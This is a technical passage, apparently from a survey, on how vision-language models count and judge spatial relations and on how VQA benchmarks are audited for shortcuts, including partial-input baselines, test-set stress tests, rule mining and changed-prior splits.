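When a model gives the wrong count but a probe can read the right one from its internal vectors, the model may have counted correctly and then failed to output the result. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* that this often happens. They showed four VLMs, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, pictures of one to nine objects. They then trained separate probes on the vector of the last text token to predict the true count, the model's answer, and whether that answer was wrong.

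On Qwen3-VL-8B, most probes for the true count were nearly perfect, while the model got between 67 and 92 percent right, depending on the set of pictures. Probes could also read the true count in earlier layers than they could read the model's answer.

The comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on more than 900 pictures of exactly the kind they were tested on, and the models were not. Training makes a large difference here. In *Counting Circuits*, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on dots from 73 to 95 percent. The objects in each picture were also of a fixed size, so area would again be a good guide to number.

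"Misaligned" in the title refers to the directions in which the two count probes read the vector. El-Shangiti and colleagues scored the similarity of these directions from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same). The linear probes were moderately similar, and the nonlinear ones scored close to 0. The score near 0 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two nonlinear probes trained on the same labels might also end up with quite different weights.

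Their steering experiment goes further than reading. With $y$ as the right count and $\hat{y}$ as the model's wrong answer, they pushed the last token's vector along

$$d = \frac{w_y - w_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}} \rVert}$$

where $w_y$ and $w_{\hat{y}}$ are the probe's weights for the two numbers. The clearest gain came on the set of pictures where the objects varied in both colour and shape. InternVL2-1B's accuracy rose there from about 27 to 46 percent, and pushes in random directions did not help. So the probe's direction does affect the answer. But the formula contains $y$, which means that the experimenter supplies the right count. If pushing towards a *wrong* number produced that number just as readily, the direction would be a dial for the output and no evidence that the model had counted correctly. They steered only this one model.

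The error probe works without such help once it is trained. When it predicted a mistake, El-Shangiti and colleagues told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average. InternVL2-4B gained the most, rising 15.6 points from 34.6 to 50.2 percent, but challenging every answer raised it slightly further, to 50.9. The probe was more useful with the weaker InternVL2-1B. On the same pictures, that model's accuracy rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent with the probe but fell to 23.5 when every answer was challenged. Even a reliable error signal doesn't require a stored count. A model that is usually off by one has only two likely answers left once it is told that its first was wrong.

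### Turning attention up and down

VLMs may miscount because they don't attend enough to the objects. Sengupta and colleagues tested this in late 2025 by changing the attention weights directly. In one version, they doubled the weights on image tokens that contained objects and halved those on the background, in the early, middle or late layers. The pictures had up to 50 objects on patterned backgrounds. Errors are averages, expressed as a percentage of the true count.

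| Layers changed | Qwen3-VL-8B, error | Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy | Kimi-VL, error | Kimi-VL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 33 | 14 | 32 |
| early | 8 | 36 | 15 | 29 |
| middle | 30 | 10 | 22 | 24 |
| late | 7 | 35 | 16 | 30 |

Directing the models' attention to the objects helped Qwen a little and Kimi not at all, so a lack of attention to objects is probably not the main problem. On real photographs, the late-layer change raised Qwen's accuracy from 22 to 26 percent but slightly increased its average error.

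The experiment is also close to a test of whether the models count by the spread of attention. In the illustration with 196 positions, the same change would make four objects look like fifteen. Changing the early or late layers had no such effect, so the models evidently don't use the spread there to count. The result for the middle layers, 8 to 24, is less clear. Qwen's error nearly quadrupled, but the figures don't show whether its answers became too high, as counting by spread would predict, or just less accurate. These layers include the ones where *Counting Circuits* places the handover in a similar model, and any large disruption there might cause counting errors.

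### Comparing two objects

The early evidence on relations comes from models judging whether two objects are the same. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two objects matched in both colour and shape. The models that started from CLIP scored at least 97 percent and worked in two stages. In the first few layers, each object's tokens attended mostly to one another. By about layer 6, they attended strongly to the other object's tokens.

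To see what the first stage produced, Lepori and colleagues searched for the part of an object's vector that held its colour and replaced it with the colour from another image. This could change the network's judgement from "different" to "same" without disturbing the shape. They also inserted colours and shapes that the network had never seen. The comparison worked best when the new vector was the sum of two familiar ones and less well for blends, so the network had learned more than a list of matching pairs. The comparison did not work at all for random vectors.

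In a harder task, the network had to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, so a pair of different-looking objects would match another such pair. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could classify each pair as "same" or "different" almost perfectly. Pushing the vectors along the probe's direction reliably flipped that judgement at layer 5, but the effect faded in later layers even though the probe stayed accurate. As in the counting transformer, the information remained readable after the network had stopped using it.

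One network, trained from scratch on a limited set of colour and shape combinations, did not learn to compare objects. It scored 76.5 percent on new images of the simple task. Extra training to store colour and shape separately raised this to 94.6 percent, but the network still performed at chance on the task with two pairs, so a network can represent objects well and still fail to relate them.

### Binding left and right to objects

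Salazar and colleagues' synthetic scenes have the same weakness as What's Up. Each scene has one shape at the top, bottom, left or right, and scenes for relation questions also have a second shape in the centre. A model can therefore answer relation questions from the first shape's position in the picture alone.

Even so, Qwen3-VL-4B processed questions about position and questions about relations differently. Salazar and colleagues patched the question's words with vectors from another picture. For questions about where a shape was in the picture, the answer always followed the image. For questions about relations, it followed the patched words 98 percent of the time, and 91 percent on natural photographs. So for relations, the model first copies visual information into the question's words and reads the answer from there. Counting seems to skip this step, since the question's words mattered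 little in *Counting Circuits*.

The model may use the indirect route only to work out which shape the question is about, rather than to compare the two shapes. On natural photographs, which have many objects to choose from, the model used the same route for most questions about a single object's location.

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, looked at what those words contain. For each location, they averaged the vectors of the words for objects at that location, after subtracting what is typical of each kind of object:

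$$\text{ID}_{\text{left}} = \text{average of } (h - \mu_{\text{kind}}) \text{ over objects on the left}$$

The researchers then swapped the location IDs of the two objects in the question without changing the image. At the most effective layer, this reversed 75.0 percent of LLaVA-1.6's answers, 93.8 percent of InternVL3.5's and 87.5 percent of Pixtral's. Random changes of the same size had far less effect, so the models attach a location to each object's name and use it to answer.

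The reversed answers don't show that the models compare the two locations, because Song and colleagues always changed both objects, and a model that looked only at the first object's side would reverse its answers too. Moving only the second object would be a better test. Their scenes with three objects in a row offer some evidence of comparison, since being in the middle of the picture doesn't determine whether an object is left or right of another. Five of the ten VLMs they tested made no mistakes on the synthetic pictures, which a model couldn't do by looking only at one object's side if any of the questions were about the middle object.

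A model must also keep track of which object the question asks it to locate and which is the reference, because swapping them reverses the answer. Song and colleagues found a direction that separates the two roles. Strengthening it on the What's Up photographs raised the share of cases where a model answered correctly with the objects in both orders by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Some errors on relation questions apparently come from confusing the two roles.

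There is one small model in which the comparison itself is visible. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained a model on rows of ten pixels, with captions such as "17 is on the left of 19", where the numbers stand for kinds of object. Each token's vector is the sum of a part for the object, $E$, and a part for its position, $P$, so the main component of the attention score splits into four terms:

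$$(E+P)\,W\,(E+P)^{\mathsf T} = EWE^{\mathsf T} + EWP^{\mathsf T} + PWE^{\mathsf T} + PWP^{\mathsf T}$$

In one head, the second term rises steadily from left to right, so the head tends to give more weight to whichever object is further right. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 per pixel. Objects at pixels 3 and 5 then score 1.5 and 2.5, and if we ignore the background, softmax gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73. Objects at pixels 7 and 9 score 3.5 and 4.5 and get the same weights, because softmax depends only on the difference between scores. The head therefore does compare the objects' positions, and it does so equally well in either half of the picture.

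When Yamamoto and colleagues set this term to zero in all the heads, accuracy fell to about 50 percent. The model could still identify which two objects were present, but not their order. It had also learned to handle pairs of objects that never appeared together in training, and training on more kinds of object helped with this much more than training on more arrangements. They found the same slope in pictures of 4 by 4 pixels, but nobody has yet shown it in a large VLM processing photographs.

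### Enumeration or estimation

A network that enumerates adds exactly one to the total for each object. A network that estimates uses some quantity that grows with the number of objects, such as area, and its estimates become less precise as the number rises. Pooling is compatible with both, because summing ones is also a form of pooling.

Huang and Chang's transformer is the best candidate for a network that enumerates objects. It made no counting errors, even though the objects came in two sizes, which made area an unreliable guide to their number, and a rectangle that filled three patches had to be counted once. It did this only for up to ten objects on a regular grid.

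VLMs that answer directly look more like estimators. Che and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to confirm or reject one number after another for the same picture, and it accepted a wider range of numbers when the objects were crowded or partly hidden. Its internal states for up to four dots formed separate clusters, while those for larger numbers overlapped. The drop in accuracy at larger numbers also suggests estimation. After training on one to ten dots, Qwen3-VL-8B got 95 percent right in that range. If it had the same small chance of error on each dot, it would get about 88 percent right for 11 to 20 dots and 80 percent for 21 to 30, but it got 48 and 18 percent. Some of that drop must come from its lack of training on those numbers, but 93 percent of its answers for 11 to 20 dots were within one of the correct number, so it had a good idea of the quantity without the exact count.

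A model can also enumerate in its written answer. *Getting to the Point* (2026) compares models trained to give the number at once with models trained to point to each object first. Replacing the image's vectors changed the answer only up to a certain layer. In most of the models that answered at once, that layer was later when there were more objects. The model could be processing a few objects per layer, or a larger estimate could take more layers to settle. In the models that pointed first, the layer was about the same for any number of objects, as we would expect if listing the objects in the answer replaces processing that would otherwise happen across the layers.

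The findings on the handover, the 43 heads and the misaligned counts fit either account, because the synthetic pictures used in those experiments nearly always had more ink when they had more objects.

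## Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

Researchers can check a benchmark for shortcuts before testing a new model on it. The oldest method is the *partial-input baseline*, which withholds part of each question and measures how often a model still answers correctly. A blind test withholds the image, but other parts can be withheld too. *MedQA-MM* (2026) reports that 13 open-model configurations averaged 62.6 percent on medical questions with nothing withheld, 54.0 without the image, 43.8 without the question text, and 29.7 with only the answer options. *ASTERISM* (2026) applies the method to 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 benchmarks. One image is enough to answer 21.2 percent of them, and the question alone is enough for another 3.0 percent.

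### Filtering out questions that need no image

The obvious remedy is to delete the questions that models answer correctly without the image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark MMStar this way in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* They gave eight language models 22,401 questions from six existing benchmarks, without the images, and kept the 11,607 that at most two models answered correctly. Three experts then picked 1,500 that they judged to depend on the image.

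The cut-off is a compromise, because models also get questions right by luck. If eight models guess independently among four options, three or more will be right 32 percent of the time, so the filter would throw out about a third of good questions. It would also lower the same models' scores on the remaining questions, from 25 percent to about 16, because it removes many of their lucky guesses. The eight models' average of 19 percent on MMStar is therefore weak evidence that the questions need their images. The 14 language models that took no part in the filtering provide better evidence, and none scored above 26.4 percent.

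A model may also answer correctly without the images because it was trained on the test questions. To estimate this, Chen and colleagues subtract the score of a VLM's original language model from the VLM's score without images. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6 percent without the images, and its language model scored 25.7 percent. But the difference can also be large because some of the original language models refused to guess. Qwen-7B scored 7.6 percent on a benchmark where guessing gets 24.3 percent, so a VLM built on it could gain a lot just by always picking an option.

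A filter also goes out of date as language models learn more. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7 percent on AI2D and 51.2 percent on MMMU, two of the benchmarks that supplied MMStar's questions. MMStar itself has remained fairly reliable. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues ran three newer models on it with and without the images. On 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2 percent), the models' combined accuracy was exactly the same with and without the image.

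Chance accounts for most of this apparent leak. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time with the image and 25 percent without it, and the two results are independent. It will be right both times on 15 percent of the questions and wrong both times on 30 percent, so the image will seem to make no difference on 45 percent of them. To estimate how many such ties chance would produce on MMStar, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the results without images among the questions 999 times. The shuffled data averaged 17.0 percent ties, 3.2 points below the observed figure. The excess was largest in mathematics and science, where knowledge can sometimes replace the picture. Of the 303 tied questions, all three models got 164 wrong both with and without the image, and only 26 right both times.

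### Training on the test set

A blind score doesn't measure what a model could learn to answer from patterns in the test itself. If the answer to most of a test's counting questions is 2, a model new to the test may guess 4 and get a low blind score, but a model trained on similar questions will soon learn the pattern.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measure this with a procedure they call the Test-set Stress-Test:

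1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts, called *folds*.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds, without the images.
3. Score it on the fifth fold. On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the right option. On a numerical question, it is a mark from 0 to 1 for how close the answer is.
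4. Start again from the original model with a different fold held out, until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. This is the question's *bias score*, $s(x)$.
5. Subtract the *zero-shot* score $s_{\text{ZS}}(x)$, which the same model gets on that question before any fine-tuning:

$$\Delta s(x) = s(x) - s_{\text{ZS}}(x)$$

Subtracting the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's score separates what the model learned from the test and what it already knew. Suppose the right answer to a counting question is 2. If the original model guesses 4 and the fine-tuned one guesses 2, they score 0 and 1, and the difference is 1. If both guess 2, the difference is 0, although the question is just as easy to answer blind.

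The table shows the averages, in percent, over all the questions in each benchmark. The last column is GPT-4o's ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions without the images, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Difference | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
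| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, use questions generated from templates. Some patterns in the answers are easy to find. Over half of VSI-Bench's counting answers are "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42.

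GPT-4o answers more than half of the MMMU questions without seeing the images, but training on the other folds hardly helps Qwen2-7B. Its score falls by 0.7 points when Brown and colleagues average probabilities and rises by 5.4 points when they count right answers. Even the larger figure is far below the gains on the template-based benchmarks, so success without images on MMMU probably comes from knowledge that models acquired in pretraining.

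A blind test misses how much training can raise a model's score, as the comparison with MMStar shows most clearly. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the untrained model scored 25.5 percent, close to its 24.2 on MMStar, so the two benchmarks would look equally sound on a blind test. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

A model can learn a benchmark's shortcuts without training on the test answers, because training data made by the same process has the same patterns. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 questions about other scenes and fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the 20.4-point gain would probably conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

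Brown and colleagues also offer a version that helps a designer find the cause. It replaces the language model with a *random forest*, a large set of simple decision trees, and gives it hand-chosen features such as the average size of each kind of object in the other folds. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the random forest scored 61.4 percent, and nearly all of its success came from that average. Dishwashers, for example, are about 90 centimetres along their longest side and vary by only 3 or 4 centimetres, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size well without seeing it. A designer could drop the dishwashers or find objects that vary more in size, such as ceiling lights.

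The audit may be flawed if questions about the same scene fall into different folds, because the model may then learn facts about that scene rather than a general pattern. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a scene in the same fold, the language model's gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

### Pruning the questions that give themselves away

A designer who has a bias score for every question can remove the most biased ones. Brown and colleagues do this in batches and recalculate the scores after each batch, because removing questions changes which of the others are predictable. For example, suppose a test has 100 counting questions and the designer wants to remove 45.

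| | Answer is 2 | Answer is 3 | Answer is 4 | Best blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 55 | 25 | 20 | 55% |
| 45 removed at once | 10 | 25 | 20 | 45% |
| 45 removed in small batches | 18 | 18 | 19 | 35% |

At first, only questions with the answer "2" have high scores, so removing 45 questions at once takes all 45 from that group and makes "3" the best guess. If the designer removes questions in small batches, they notice when "2" stops being the best guess and start removing other questions too.

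Brown and colleagues made the released version of the benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with filters written by hand for each type of question rather than with this procedure. One filter removes questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. Together the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54 percent. The table compares the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score on the remaining questions with its scores when the same share was removed in other ways.

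| Questions removed | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| 54%, at random | | | 12.4 |
| 54%, by automatic pruning within each type | | | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| 54%, by hand-written filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The filters target questions that a blind guess gets right, so the lower blind score is expected. The comparison with random removal shows that the gap between the two scores widens because of which questions are removed, not how many. On MMMU, where there was little to learn from the other folds, removing the 100 highest-scoring questions changed the gap no more than random removal did.

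Filtering leaves some kinds of question poorly covered. The filters removed 324 of the 378 medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 5 of the 217 easy ones, so the easy ones now outnumber the medium ones by almost four to one. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, and Brown and colleagues released the filtered version as a separate test. Filtering may also penalise good judgement. A person who can't see a table clearly will sensibly assume that it is about as big as most tables, but the test now contains few objects of average size.

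There is no single correct set of questions to remove. When the language model chose 200 questions and the random forest chose 1,000, only 68 questions were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the pruned benchmark, so it may have new patterns.

### Rules that combine words and objects

A text-only probe can't find a shortcut that uses the image. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues searched for such shortcuts in VQA v2 in *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021). They reduced each training example to a list of the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer. The list leaves out word order and object positions, so no rule based on it can express a relation such as "left of".

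An algorithm then looked for combinations that occurred in at least about eight examples. "What", "sport" and a racket in the image often occur with the answer "tennis", which gives the rule

$$\{\textit{what},\ \textit{sport},\ \text{racket in image}\} \rightarrow \textit{tennis}$$

Dancette and colleagues discarded every rule that was right less than 30 percent of the time. If two rules had the same cues but different answers, they kept the more accurate one. They also dropped a longer rule if a shorter one with the same answer was more accurate, so "is, there → yes" would replace "is, there, cat → yes".

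This left about 1.12 million rules, more than two for every training question. About 90 percent of them combined words with objects. The tennis rule was right for 98 percent of the 667 training questions it matched and 99 percent of the 291 validation questions it matched. One exception is the question "What sport field is in the background?" about a picture with a racket, where the answer is soccer.

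Dancette and colleagues used such exceptions to build a test called VQA-CE, for "counterexamples". It contains 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. Another 147,681 questions, for which at least one rule is right, form the "easy" set. Both sets come from the ordinary validation data, so anyone can test a model trained on VQA v2 without retraining it. The figures below are percentages.

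| System | All questions | Easy | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mined rules alone | 42.3 | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Question-only network | 44.1 | 58.6 | 11.6 |
| Yang and colleagues' attention over a grid | 55.6 | 68.5 | 26.6 |
| Anderson and colleagues' attention over boxes | 63.5 | 76.7 | 33.9 |
| BLOCK, with a more complex fusion step | 63.9 | 77.7 | 32.9 |
| ViLBERT, pretrained on image captions | 67.8 | 80.5 | 39.2 |

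Every network does far worse on the counterexamples, and Dancette and colleagues conclude that all of them exploit shortcuts. The drop somewhat exaggerates how much the networks rely on shortcuts. Most yes/no questions are in the easy set, while the counterexamples include more questions starting with "what", "where" or "why", which have many possible answers, so even a network without shortcuts would probably do worse on them. Comparing BLOCK with Anderson and colleagues' network avoids much of this problem, because both are tested on the same questions. BLOCK scores slightly higher overall only because of the easy questions, where it scores a point higher; on the counterexamples it scores a point lower.

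Dancette and colleagues also looked for rules that a network's answers always matched. One rule gives "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions and was wrong on 4. Both ViLBERT and the network from Anderson and colleagues gave the rule's answer all 31 times, including those 4, but the question-only network never did.

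This is closer to proof that the networks use the shortcut, but the rule is one of the best matches among more than a million rules, and some would match by luck. A few of the counterexamples also come from mistakes by the object detector, which in one case mistook a scooter for a skateboard. Both networks also rely on detected objects, so they may have misidentified the object in the same way rather than ignored the question.

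Methods developed to stop networks from relying on the question alone helped little or not at all on the counterexamples. Applied to Anderson and colleagues' network, these methods had gained up to about 20 points on VQA-CP, where answer frequencies differ between training and testing. On the counterexamples, the best of seven gained half a point, and RUBi lost 1.7. One method that had gained 19 points on VQA-CP also gained about half a point there, but it lost 14.6 on the easy questions. Researchers designed many of these methods knowing that VQA-CP roughly reverses the answer frequencies, which doesn't help on data where the frequencies stay the same.

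### Giveaways in tests of unanswerable questions

Some benchmarks test whether a model notices that a question can't be answered from the image. Their designers often make these questions by altering ordinary ones so that they can't be answered, and the changes can leave traces. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) checked for such traces using small classifiers that had to tell answerable from unanswerable questions from the text alone or the image alone. The classifiers took the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as input, and they were always tested on examples held out from training. Guessing scores about 50 percent in most rows and 57 percent in the first.

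| Benchmark and how its designers made questions unanswerable | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, right option deleted | 99.8 | 57.4 |
| MM-UPD, options that don't fit the question | 98.1 | 50.0 |
| MM-UPD, image that doesn't fit the question | 50.0 | 74.7 |
| TUBench, cells of a table blanked out | 50.0 | 99.7 |
| UNK-VQA, several kinds of edits | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| VAD-R, unedited photographs | 48.2 | 47.6 |

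In the first four rows, the shortcut is always in the part that the designers changed. A model could score almost perfectly on the table questions by checking for blank cells, without reading the question to see whether the missing cell matters. The unchanged part doesn't help a model predict whether a question is answerable, presumably because the same text or image appears in both an answerable and an unanswerable version.

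To build their benchmark, VAD-R, He and Chen had a model write questions about unedited photographs and kept 30,386 after a first check. They trained a text-only classifier to predict which questions were unanswerable and kept the 8,357 that were hardest for it to classify. A second model checked the 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions among these against the images, and 926 passed. He and Chen added an equal number of answerable questions, for a total of 1,852.

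The low pass rate suggests that keeping the hardest questions also keeps mislabelled ones, because a wrong label is hard for any classifier to predict. The second check was therefore essential, and even after it a human reviewer confirmed only 93 of 100 sampled annotations.

The near-chance scores in the last row are also weaker evidence against a shortcut than they seem, because He and Chen tested VAD-R on only 300 questions, which leaves about 240 for training the classifier each time. That is enough to find a pattern as obvious as blank cells, which a classifier learned from 320 examples in TUBench, but the classifier might miss a subtler one.

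### A generator with and without the shortcut

Dataset designers can decide in advance which shortcuts will work if they generate the images, whereas with photographs they can only remove the shortcuts they find. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) generates grids of coloured shapes and questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" Its generator controls two kinds of cue. A *keyword* cue links words such as "red" and "square" directly to an answer, ignoring the relation. A *background* cue comes from the rest of the scene, such as which kind of shape is most common in the grid.

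The generator makes two versions of the dataset. In the *spurious* version, all the red squares are left of the blue circle, so counting every red square always gives the right answer. In the *pure* version, the generator puts extra red squares elsewhere in the grid. Answer frequencies are almost the same in both versions, so they can't explain a difference between networks trained on different versions.

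Questions with several reference objects allow another shortcut, which is to ignore one of them. Suppose the question asks for red squares left of the blue circle and above the green triangle. A network that ignores the circle would count all the red squares above the triangle. To make this fail, the generator puts a red square above the triangle but not left of the circle. In general, if $V_i$ is the set of grid cells that satisfy condition $i$, the generator puts an extra target in

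$$C_k = \Big(\bigcap_{i \neq k} V_i\Big) \setminus V_k$$

for each condition $k$. These are the cells that satisfy every condition except $k$, so a network that skips $k$ counts at least one object too many.

CLEVR requires that a relation be needed to identify the right object, but the answer may be the same without the relation, as can be seen from CLEVR's effective questions. For counting questions, the pure version of GridVQA-X comes much closer to ensuring that the answer depends on the relation, though it can't always do so because sometimes no cell meets the requirements. In crowded grids with two reference objects, a network that ignores one of them would still count correctly about 16 percent of the time. Over the whole pure version, counting by keyword succeeds 36 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent in the spurious version. The 36 percent is partly due to yes/no questions,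 because if there is a red square left of the circle, a network that looks for a red square anywhere will also answer "yes".

Belsare and colleagues trained the same type of network on each version. The one trained on the spurious version got every question right on its own data but only 49 percent on the pure data. Even that score overstates its ability, because it includes questions without any relation, such as "Is there any red circle?", which the network still answered perfectly. On counting questions that name both colour and shape, it got 36 percent with one reference object and 8 percent with two in sparse grids. In crowded grids, it got 6 and 2 percent. The network trained on the pure version got 100 percent on all of these, so the failure comes from the training data, not the architecture.

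The repair creates a new pattern, because the extra red squares usually make red squares the most common kind of object in the grid. In one group of counting questions, the kind of object asked about was the most common kind 99 percent of the time. A network could therefore often tell from the image alone which kind of object the question is about, though it would still have to work out how many of those objects meet the conditions.

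### From an available shortcut to a used one

An audit shows which shortcuts a dataset allows, but not whether a model takes them. On the medical questions of *MedQA-MM*, models scored about 9 points higher on average with the image than without it. They may have relied on the image only for that gain, or they may have examined it for every question, including those they could have answered without it. The averages are consistent with both explanations. *MedQA-MM* warns against concluding that the images are irrelevant, since the full input usually gave the best results.

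VSI-Bench contains shortcuts that LLaVA-Video-7B learned to exploit only through fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 25.9 percent without the video and 10.8 points higher with it. Switching to the debiased version of the benchmark barely changed this gap, which rose to 11.0 points. After fine-tuning, the same switch widened the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

Belsare and colleagues tested whether heat maps, which mark the parts of an image behind an answer, show what a model uses. They tried them on their two networks, whose methods they already knew. One technique, MultiViz, put about 44 percent of its weight on the relevant objects for both networks. Another, MultiSHAP, put 69 percent there for the network with the shortcut and 62 percent for the one without it. Treating more weight on the relevant objects as a sign of sound reasoning would therefore have favored the network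 with the shortcut under MultiSHAP.

A dataset can pass an audit and still contain shortcuts, even if the audit takes the image into account. Dancette and colleagues' rules include the objects in an image but not their positions, so they would miss a shortcut such as judging distance by how high an object appears in the picture.

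## Testing a trained model on changed data

To find out whether a trained model uses a shortcut that its dataset allows, researchers change the data so that the shortcut gives wrong answers, keep everything else as similar as they can, and compare scores. A large drop is evidence that the model relied on whatever they changed, provided the new questions aren't harder for some other reason.

### Changed answer frequencies

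Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, introduced VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped them by answer and question type (the first few words). "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if the answer to both is "white". They put each whole group into either a new training set or a new test set, so the answer frequencies in the two sets are very different. In the version based on the original VQA dataset, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

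The kinds of photographs stay the same, and 99 percent of the content words in the test questions also occur in training, so unfamiliar scenes and words explain little of any drop in accuracy. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of systems trained and tested on each split. One system is a *neural module network*, which a program assembles for each question from small parts that each do one operation.

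| System | All, ordinary split | All, VQA-CP | Yes/no, VQA-CP | Number, ordinary split | Number, VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only LSTM | 43.0 | 16.0 | 35.1 | 31.0 | 11.6 |
| The same with the image | 51.6 | 19.7 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 11.4 |
| Yang and colleagues' attention network | 52.0 | 25.0 | 38.4 | 34.6 | 11.1 |
| Neural module network | 51.6 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 33.2 | 11.9 |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 59.7 | 36.3 | 41.0 | 37.5 | 12.0 |

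The yes/no scores are the clearest evidence of a shortcut. The best network scored 41 percent, while random guessing would score about 50 percent. Poor recognition can lower a score to about 50 percent, but only a misleading rule can push it well below that.

On questions answered with a number, the networks that were given the image did no better than the one that wasn't. They may still be able to count. If the test set has "How many" questions with the answer "2", the training set has none, so a network could recognise two dogs and still have learned that "2" is never the answer to "How many". The drop shows that the networks use answer frequencies, which is sensible while the frequencies hold, but it doesn't show that they ignore the image. On the remaining questions, which mostly ask for a colour or an object, the challenge winner's accuracy fell only from 51.8 to 40.6 percent.

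A gentler test leaves the training data unchanged. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2021) introduced GQA-OOD, a test built from GQA, a dataset of generated questions about photographs. It groups similar test questions and counts an answer as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. Suppose a group has 100 questions about the colour of bananas, and the answer is "yellow" for 70, "green" for 15, "brown" for 10 and "black" for 5. The average is 25 questions per answer, so the limit is 30, and every answer except "yellow" is rare.

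Models were less accurate on questions with rare answers. This comparison is easy to make with any model because the same trained model answers both sets of questions. But training also includes fewer examples of rare answers, and some of these answers may be harder to recognise, so part of the difference would remain even without a shortcut.

### Odd counts in training, even counts in the test

Counting allows a neater change, because a system that can count one dog and three dogs should also be able to count two. In *Overcoming Statistical Shortcuts for Open-ended Visual Counting*, Dancette, Cadene and colleagues (2020) removed 90 percent of the even-numbered answers from TallyQA's training set and 90 percent of the odd-numbered ones from its test set. This left 87,289 odd and 13,707 even answers for training, and 2,328 odd and 15,451 even ones for testing. The frequencies of words in the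 questions and objects in the images barely changed.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column is for held-out questions whose answers are mostly odd, as in the training set. Object detection is enough to answer TallyQA's simple questions but not its complex ones.

| System | Mostly odd | Mostly even, simple | Mostly even, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53.8 | 13.1 | 29.0 |
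| Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett's box-counting component | 67.5 | 18.0 | 20.4 |
| TallyQA's own counter | 69.5 | 30.6 | 26.7 |
| TallyQA's own counter, trained to output a quantity | 61.4 | 37.3 | 28.6 |
| Spatial Counting Network | 54.8 | 48.2 | 32.5 |

TallyQA's own counter was 85 points less accurate when the right answer was 2 than when it was 1. Like most VQA networks of its time, it chose an answer from a list, treating "1", "2" and "3" as separate labels with no order. Such a classifier learns to avoid "2" if that answer is rarely right in training.

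Dancette and colleagues designed the Spatial Counting Network for this test. It combines each object proposal with the question, lets the boxes exchange information so that it can recognise duplicates, and gives each box $i$ a score $c_i$ between 0 and 1. The count $\hat c$ is the sum of the scores, rounded to a whole number. With $c$ as the right count and $n$ boxes, training minimises

$$(\hat c - c)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(c_i), \qquad H(c_i) = -c_i\log c_i - (1-c_i)\log(1-c_i)$$

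The first term treats the count as a quantity, so it penalizes an answer of 3 for two dogs less than an answer of 7. The second term is zero for scores of 0 or 1 and largest for 0.5, which pushes the network to count each box fully or leave it out. Without this term, the network gave fractional scores to several overlapping boxes on two giraffes, got a total of 2.71 and answered 3. With it, the network marked one box per giraffe. Such a network can answer 2 even if it has trained only on answers of 1 and 3, because two boxes with a score of 1 add up to 2.

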